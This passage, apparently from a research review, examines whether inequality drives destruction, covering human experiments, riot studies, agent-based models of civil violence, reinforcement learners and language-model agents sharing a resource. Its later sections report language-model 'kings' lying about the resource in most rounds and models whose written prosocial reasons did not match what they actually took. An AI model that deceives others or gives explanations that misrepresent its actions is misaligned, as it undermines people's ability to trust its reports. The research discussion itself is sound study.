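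These experiments gave conflicting results on whether inequality increases destruction overall. In Parklife and the ticket experiment, the disadvantaged side did more damage, and the losers in Berger and colleagues' experiment destroyed more than anybody else. But the winners' behavior in that experiment shows that the worse-off person isn't always more destructive. Most of this damage didn't benefit the person who did it. When harming others does bring a benefit, absolute need can matter more than comparison with others.

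### Scarcity and desperation

*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* describes four experiments in which people in small artificial societies could cooperate with others or steal from them. In some versions, anyone who stayed below a threshold of 100 or 200 points suffered a heavy loss. In all four experiments, people stole more when they had fallen below the threshold. In versions without a threshold, having few points had only a weak effect on stealing.

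Relative deprivation can't explain that difference, because people with few points were equally far behind in both versions. The threshold gave them a reason to gamble, since they had little more to lose if caught and might escape disaster if not. The model behind the experiments predicted that harsher punishment wouldn't deter such people, but the results tended to go against this.

Inequality still mattered, because it pushed more people below the threshold. Suppose five people have 750 points in total and the threshold is 100. If each has 150, nobody is desperate, but if they have 400, 200, 90, 40 and 20, three people are desperate. In the experiments, greater inequality led to more stealing, less trust and less cooperation, as the model predicts, and none of this requires envy. Thieves in these societies take points to use them, so stealing resembles overusing a resource rather than destroying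 it.

Some evidence links scarcity to pure destruction as well. Berger and colleagues cite Prediger and colleagues (2014), who found that people's behaviour in the joy-of-destruction game varied with how intensely they compete for limited resources in everyday life. This is a correlation, and people who compete for scarce resources probably differ from others in many ways. Scarcity could also make people more spiteful simply because they have learned to expect spite from their neighbours. Expecting spite was among the best predictors of destruction in Berger and colleagues' data.

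### Does relative deprivation predict riots?

Political scientists largely gave up on relative deprivation as a general explanation of riots after testing it on historical records. Seymour Spilerman found in 1976 that the severity of racial disorders in American cities during the 1960s was not apparently related to several measures of economic deprivation there. David Snyder and Charles Tilly found no link between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. When Edward Muller asked people how their work, income and housing compared with those of others, their answers were only weakly related to their willingness to take part in political violence.

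The frustration explanation of riots also has conceptual problems. Sports fans riot after their team wins, when they have nothing to be frustrated about. Clark McPhail pointed out that people join a riot for many reasons, including keeping friends company, looting, and trying to talk others out of violence. Tilly and others added that individual anger doesn't explain how hundreds of people come to act together at the same moment.

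Richardson and colleagues reply that the historical tests measured the wrong thing, because the theory concerns what people feel, which income statistics may not capture. People compare themselves with neighbours and colleagues, not with a national average, and they tolerate considerable inequality if they think it is fair. It also matters whether they feel deprived as individuals or as a group. *Status-Based Asymmetries in Relative Deprivation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that, in earlier research, feeling personally deprived mainly predicts outcomes such as poorer mental health, while feeling that one's group is deprived predicts bias against other groups and support for collective action.

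The experiments support part of this reply. In Kassab and colleagues' data, perceived unfairness predicted destruction much better than the size of the actual disadvantage. But Muller had already asked people how they saw their own position, and he still found only a weak relation. The reply also makes the theory harder to test on real riots, because researchers must know how people felt beforehand. If they ask afterwards, as in Parklife, they can't tell whether the resentment came first.

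The historical findings and the experiments may both be right. Suppose that in each of 100 cities, 30% of residents feel unfairly deprived, and that no riot can start without such people. Suppose a riot also needs a trigger, such as a police shooting, and that ten of the cities have one and riot. Deprivation is then a cause of every riot, but there would be no correlation between deprivation and rioting across the cities, because deprivation is the same in all of them.

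## Do learned agents behave as the theories predict?

Researchers can rerun a simulation with different incomes, which they cannot do with a riot. Simulated people and learning agents have both done damage in such experiments, but for different reasons. In some models, the programmer writes a rule that makes an aggrieved agent rebel or destroy things. Other agents start without such a rule and have to discover that damage increases their reward. The envious agents in Take apples fall in between, because Hughes and colleagues gave them a motive but left them to learn how to act on it.

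### Models with the grievance written in

The best-known model with a written rule is Joshua Epstein's. Epstein (2002), in *Modeling civil violence*, scattered citizens and police over a grid and gave each citizen a grievance:

G = H × (1 − L)

H is the citizen's hardship, a random number between 0 and 1, and L is the government's legitimacy, which is the same for everyone. Each citizen also estimates its chance of arrest from the number of police (C) and rebels (A) in view, counting itself as a rebel:

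P = 1 − e^(−kC/A)

Here k is a constant. The net risk is P multiplied by the citizen's aversion to risk, R. The citizen rebels if G − RP is above a threshold T, and otherwise stays quiet.

Mesa's *Epstein Civil Violence Model*, a ready-made version for programmers, uses default values of L = 0.8, T = 0.1 and k = 2.3. With these values, a citizen with a hardship of 0.9 and a risk aversion of 0.5 has a grievance of 0.18. When one police officer and no other rebels are in view, the citizen's estimated chance of arrest is 0.90 and its net risk is 0.45, so it stays quiet. With 13 other rebels in view, the estimate drops to 0.15 and the net risk to 0.076. Grievance then exceeds net risk by 0.104, just above the threshold of 0.1, and the citizen joins in. If the government's legitimacy falls to 0.5, the citizen joins in with only one other rebel in view.

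Each person who joins lowers the risk for the next, so the model produces sudden outbursts of violence. But the exact formula matters a lot. In the version that comes with NetLogo, a programming environment for such models, the estimated chance of arrest is zero if the rebels outnumber the police in view and 0.99 otherwise. Under that rule, the citizen with a grievance of 0.18 needs only one fellow rebel instead of 13.

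Hardship in Epstein's model is random, so it is unrelated to income. *Rebellion on Sugarscape* (Pan, 2019) links the two by placing citizens on an imaginary land where sugar is plentiful in some places and absent in others. Citizens collect the sugar where they live, and those on poor land feel more hardship. The government takes 30% in tax. In the main runs, there are 1,750 citizens, who do not move, and the government starts with 100 police. Each officer needs five units of sugar to survive, and adding a new one takes ten.

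| Use of the tax money | Police | Rebellion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on existing police | 100 | Mass outbursts from time to time, in poor areas |
| Half on existing police, half on new police | 158 | One or two rebels occasionally, with about 18 to 20 citizens in jail |
| All on new police | 90 | Constant and widespread in poor areas |
| Half on existing police, half on the poor | 100 | Very few rebels, with at most five citizens in jail |

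Spending everything on new police backfired because existing officers died faster than the government could replace them. Helping the poor nearly ended the rebellion, but when Pan raised the tax to 50%, many citizens in poor areas rebelled even though the government gave some of the money back to the poor. He describes these runs without giving statistics.

Citizens in this model never compare themselves with anyone, so if all the land were equally barren, they would be equal and still all have a strong grievance. The rule ties hardship to wealth, so helping the poor reduces their hardship and, predictably, they rebel less. The budget results are more informative because Pan didn't build in the result that a government could end up with fewer police by hiring more.

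Malhotra, Li and Pisupati (2025), in *AgentZero++*, replaced grievance with fear. Threats appear at random on a grid, and each agent has a disposition to destroy:

D = A + P + C − θ

An agent destroys the patches around it when the sum of its fear, its estimate of the danger from what it remembers seeing, and the influence of agents connected to it exceeds its threshold. The more afraid it is, the wider the area it destroys. For example, an agent with a fear of 0.3, a danger estimate of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6 does nothing on its own, but starts destroying patches if its connections add 0.2.

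These agents learn only how afraid to be. Their fear grows with exposure to threats and fades afterwards, but the programmer decides in advance what a frightened agent does. When Malhotra and colleagues let frightened agents run away, the agents destroyed fewer patches. Agents with longer memories stayed disposed to destroy for longer. The evidence is mostly plots from runs with three or five agents. The agents don't earn anything, so these runs don't test the effect of unequal reward.

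Models like these can show how a given grievance or fear spreads through a crowd. They can't show that inequality by itself leads to destruction, because the link from hardship or fear to destruction is one of their assumptions.

Even a perfect match with real riots wouldn't prove that the assumption was right, because different accounts of why people riot can produce nearly the same riots. *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest* (Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley, 2024) used a program that mutates and recombines rules to look for a substitute for Epstein's rule. The best substitute scored 98.07% at predicting which citizens would riot, on a measure that gives equal weight to rioters and non-rioters, and the riots it produced were hard to tell from those from Epstein's rule. Yet the new rule ignores risk aversion, compares hardship with the square of legitimacy,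 and lets citizens who are already rioting continue without any grievance, as long as they see almost no chance of arrest.

### Expectation and disappointment in a learner

Some of the quantities a learning agent computes resemble parts of the theories about people, although the agent has no grievance formula. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers in which designers used such resemblances to give agents something like emotions. Several designers treated the value estimate as hope or fear, and the prediction error as joy or distress. The prediction error, which is the part in square brackets in the Q-learning formula, is what the agent got, plus what it can now expect, minus what it had expected.

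| Ingredient of the theories | Closest quantity in a learner | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | Value estimate, Q(o, a) | It is a forecast, with no idea of what the agent deserves |
| Disappointment | Negative prediction error | It fades as the estimate adjusts, and it isn't directed at anyone |
| Comparison with others | Comparison term | It exists only if a programmer adds it |
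| Group identity | Shared reward | It changes what agents earn, which identity need not do |

Suppose an agent has long received a reward of 1.5 per apple, and a researcher cuts this to 0.5. If each apple moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way to the new value, the prediction error is −1 for the first apple, −0.9 for the second, and about a tenth of its original size after 22 apples. This error is something like disappointment, but an agent that has received 0.5 from the start doesn't have it once it has learned, even if its neighbours receive three times as much. This only partly resembles Gurr's theory, because people can go on thinking for years that they *ought* to have more.

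The prediction error also doesn't directly raise the agent's estimate for harmful acts. After a disappointing apple, the agent lowers its estimate for picking apples and leaves its estimate for firing the beam unchanged. This can lead to more firing, but only because picking now looks worse by comparison. Suppose the agent values picking at 1.5 and firing, which leads to more apples later, at 0.9. A pay cut then reduces their true values to 0.5 and 0.3. The agent keeps picking until, after nine apples, its estimate for picking falls below 0.9. It then switches between firing and picking as both estimates fall. After it has fired 11 times, its estimate for firing is just below 0.5, the new value of picking, and it goes back to picking.

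After its reward was cut, the agent fired only because firing was its second-best option. It would have walked to another patch if that had been second best. An observer would still see a burst of aggression after the cut, as frustration-aggression theory predicts.

Designers can also make an emotion affect behaviour directly. In one system that Moerland and colleagues describe, anger affects how randomly the agent chooses its actions. An agent in Harvest that acted more randomly would fire more often, but it would also turn and stand still more often. In another system they describe, an agent counts as angry when it cooperates and others defect, which is closer to a sense of unfairness. To make an angry agent destroy things deliberately, a designer would have to reward destruction or write a rule for it, and the experiment would then have the same weakness as Epstein's model.

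A comparison term is a milder form of the same problem. It gives the agent a reason to reduce a rival's reward, but the agent still has to learn how. An experiment with such a term can therefore test whether envy would lead to damage in a particular game, but not whether unequal reward makes agents envious.

Shared reward is a poor substitute for group identity. In the spinning dancer experiment, people's beliefs about their teammates changed how they reacted to inequality, even though those beliefs did not affect what anyone could earn. A plain learning agent would ignore such information unless it helped predict reward.

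### Telling the explanations apart

Agents with low rewards might do more damage than agents with high rewards for several reasons. They may gain from the damage, or a comparison term in their reward may penalize them for receiving less than others. Their small rewards may also slow their learning, or they may be reacting to a drop in reward.

Three changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. The researcher could remove other agents' rewards from what each agent observes and from the calculation of its own reward. The researcher could also make damage useless to the agent that does it, or equalise pay halfway through training by moving agents on 0.5 and 1.5 points per apple to 1. In the table, all of an agent's rewards are assumed to scale with its pay.

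| Explanation | Others' rewards hidden | Damage brings no gain | Pay equalised midway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interested gain | No change | Damage stops | No lasting change |
| Comparison term | Damage stops | Damage continues if richer agents lose enough more than the actor | Damage fades as the gap closes |
| Slow learning from small rewards | No change | Damage early in training, then none | The difference between the two types fades |
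| Frustration-like response | No change | A short burst after pay falls | Agents whose pay fell start doing damage |

Equalising rewards is the most revealing test, because the envy and frustration explanations predict opposite results. If envy drives the damage, the formerly poor agents should do less of it. If frustration at falling rewards drives it, the formerly rich agents should become the destructive ones. Raising every agent to 1.5 would be a further check, since no agent's reward would fall.

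Existing experiments test only some of the predictions in the table. DeepMind's agents in Harvest couldn't see each other's earnings but still tagged each other when apples were scarce, which suggests self-interest. Envious agents in Take apples pressed the button even though it gained them no apples, as the comparison term predicts. If Demir and colleagues' low-paid agents with a social value orientation did target high-paid ones, that also fits the comparison term. Nobody appears to have equalised pay partway through an experiment.

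The most interesting result would be one that fits none of the four rows. If low-reward agents without a comparison term kept doing useless damage late in training, with no fall in reward, unequal reward might be causing destruction through some other mechanism.

### Language models sharing a resource

Large language models are trained on many accounts of envy, tyranny and revolt, so they might behave like aggrieved people without a programmer adding a comparison term. Researchers have put them in charge of shared resources since *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In GovSim, five agents, each running its own copy of the same model, share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture and can discuss how much to take.

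Most models ruined the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Success depended heavily on the agents talking to each other. When the researchers disrupted the groups, inequality rose and cooperation sometimes collapsed, but the disruption caused the inequality. One suggested explanation for the failures is that the agents don't foresee the long-term effects of what they take. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt meant to fix this by telling each agent how much everybody can take before the resource starts to shrink.

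GovSim's agents all have the same rights. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent takes between $0 and $30, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. An agent's payoff for the round is

(amount taken)/3 + (amount remaining)/4

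so taking $3 earns an agent one point but costs all four agents 0.75 points each. The agent gains a quarter of a point, and the group loses two.

In the equal version, all four "citizens" choose at the same time. In the second version, a "boss" chooses after three "workers" and sees what they took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything that three "peasants" leave in the pool. In the fourth, the king also tells the peasants how big the pool is, and can lie. The payoff formula is the same for every agent, even when their power is unequal.

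The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Each figure comes from only five runs.

| Model | Citizens | Boss | King | King who can lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borah tested five more models, and across all 11, the pool collapsed sooner the more the dominant agent took. Limiting that agent to $30 per round, the only difference between a boss and a king, raised the pool's average lifetime in these six models from 4.5 to 8.2 rounds. When kings could lie, they gave the wrong figure in 108 of 115 rounds, but this didn't significantly shorten the life of the pool. (All of these models have newer successors, which may behave differently.)

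Emptying the pool was usually bad for the kings too, so greed doesn't fully explain why they did it. Suppose the peasants take $12 each in every round, which leaves $84. A king that takes all of it gets 28 points, and the game ends. A king that takes $24 gets 23 points and leaves $60, which grows back to $120. If it does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the 12th and last, it ends with 281 points. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left in the first round, so they lost most of what they could have earned. *Draining the Energy Commons* compares agents' use of a resource with calculated benchmarks for a planner who serves the whole group and for users who act only for themselves, which offers a way to tell selfishness from poor planning.

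### Did the peasants overuse the pool?

Borah counted how often each agent took more than an equal share of the amount that could be taken while keeping the pool stable. In four of the six models, peasants did this far more often than citizens. The rate was 8% for citizens and 64% for peasants in GPT-5, 9% and 68% in o3, 8% and 50% in Llama, and 20% and 100% in o4-mini. GPT-4o's peasants almost never did it.

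The king changed the peasants' incentives as well as putting them at a disadvantage, so their overuse may not be a response to the disadvantage itself. If a peasant expects the king to take whatever is left, it gains nothing by leaving money in the pool. Taking $3 then gains it a full point instead of a quarter of one, so a selfish peasant benefits four times as much from taking. The expectation that others will take the resource also causes much of the overuse in Harvest, where the agents feel no resentment.

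The measure exaggerates the change because an equal share is an eighth of the current pool, so it shrinks as the pool does. A peasant that takes $9 every round is within its share while the pool is full, but counts as exceeding its share once the pool falls below $72. The figures for citizens are also uncertain because, according to another table in the same paper, no citizen ever exceeded its share.

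The peasants could hurt the king only by taking more for themselves, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have damaged the pool at their own expense.

### What the models wrote and what they did

The agents explained their reasoning before each decision, and two people sorted 360 of these explanations into "prosocial" and "individualistic". The explanations often didn't match what the agents did. Llama's kings gave prosocial reasons 57% of the time, yet they took $60 in the first round, and the pool was empty after two rounds. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every question on a separate test of how much an agent can sustainably take, but still emptied the pool almost immediately.

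GPT-4o's kings came closest to doing what they wrote. They gave prosocial reasons 90% of the time. In the second-to-last round, one king still wrote about sustainability and took about $15. In the last round, it wrote that it no longer needed to consider sustainability and took about $75. But a purely selfish king that planned ahead would also hold back until the last round and then take as much as it could, so the "prosocial" label is based only on what the kings wrote.

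GPT-5's peasants mostly gave individualistic reasons, often arguing that cooperation was pointless under a king with no limits. This sounds more like resignation than anger. But the people sorting the explanations had only two labels, which left out a third type from the theory they were using, "competitive", for agents that want to do better than others. They would have had to put an envious or spiteful peasant under one of the two labels they had.

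Borah also compared the kings with people in the 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker on which the game is based. The human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's king came closest of the six models, taking $17.40 in the first round. The human amount is evidence of generosity because the people played only one round, so a king who left money in the pool gave up some of his own earnings. GPT-4o's similar amount is not, because its king had 11 more rounds to come and lost nothing by waiting.

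Words like "king" and "peasant" might have led the models to act out a familiar story. To check, Borah gave two models the king version with neutral names. GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. For these two models at least, the outcome depended more on the rules than on the names.

### Do human patterns carry over from text?

Other evidence suggests that language models are unreliable stand-ins for people in such games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared 12 models with results from experiments on people. Only one matched the average human offer in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time, depending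 on the study, while each model cooperated either far more often than that or not at all.

A much simpler program, a Roth–Erev learner, did better, cooperating in 42% of rounds, which is within the human range. This kind of learner becomes more likely to repeat an action the more reward that action has brought. It was not trained on text about people and has no feelings, so behaviour within the human range is weak evidence of human motives. It also failed to reproduce another human pattern, the steady fall in contributions to a common fund.

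*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not just as simulations of human society. On this view, researchers should test how language models respond to unequal reward instead of assuming that they resent it as people do.

A small change to Borah's game would provide such a test. All four agents would be citizens with equal power, but two would earn less. The researcher would have to halve both parts of their payoff, because if only the part for taking money were halved, a low-paid agent would gain 0.5 points from taking $3 and lose 0.75, so self-interest alone would make it take less. With both parts halved, it would still gain slightly by taking, and a purely selfish agent would behave as before. If low-paid agents then took more than citizens in a group where everyone earned the lower rate,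 the cause would probably be something the model had learned before the game. Telling only some of the groups about the difference in pay would show whether the agents were reacting to earning less than others.
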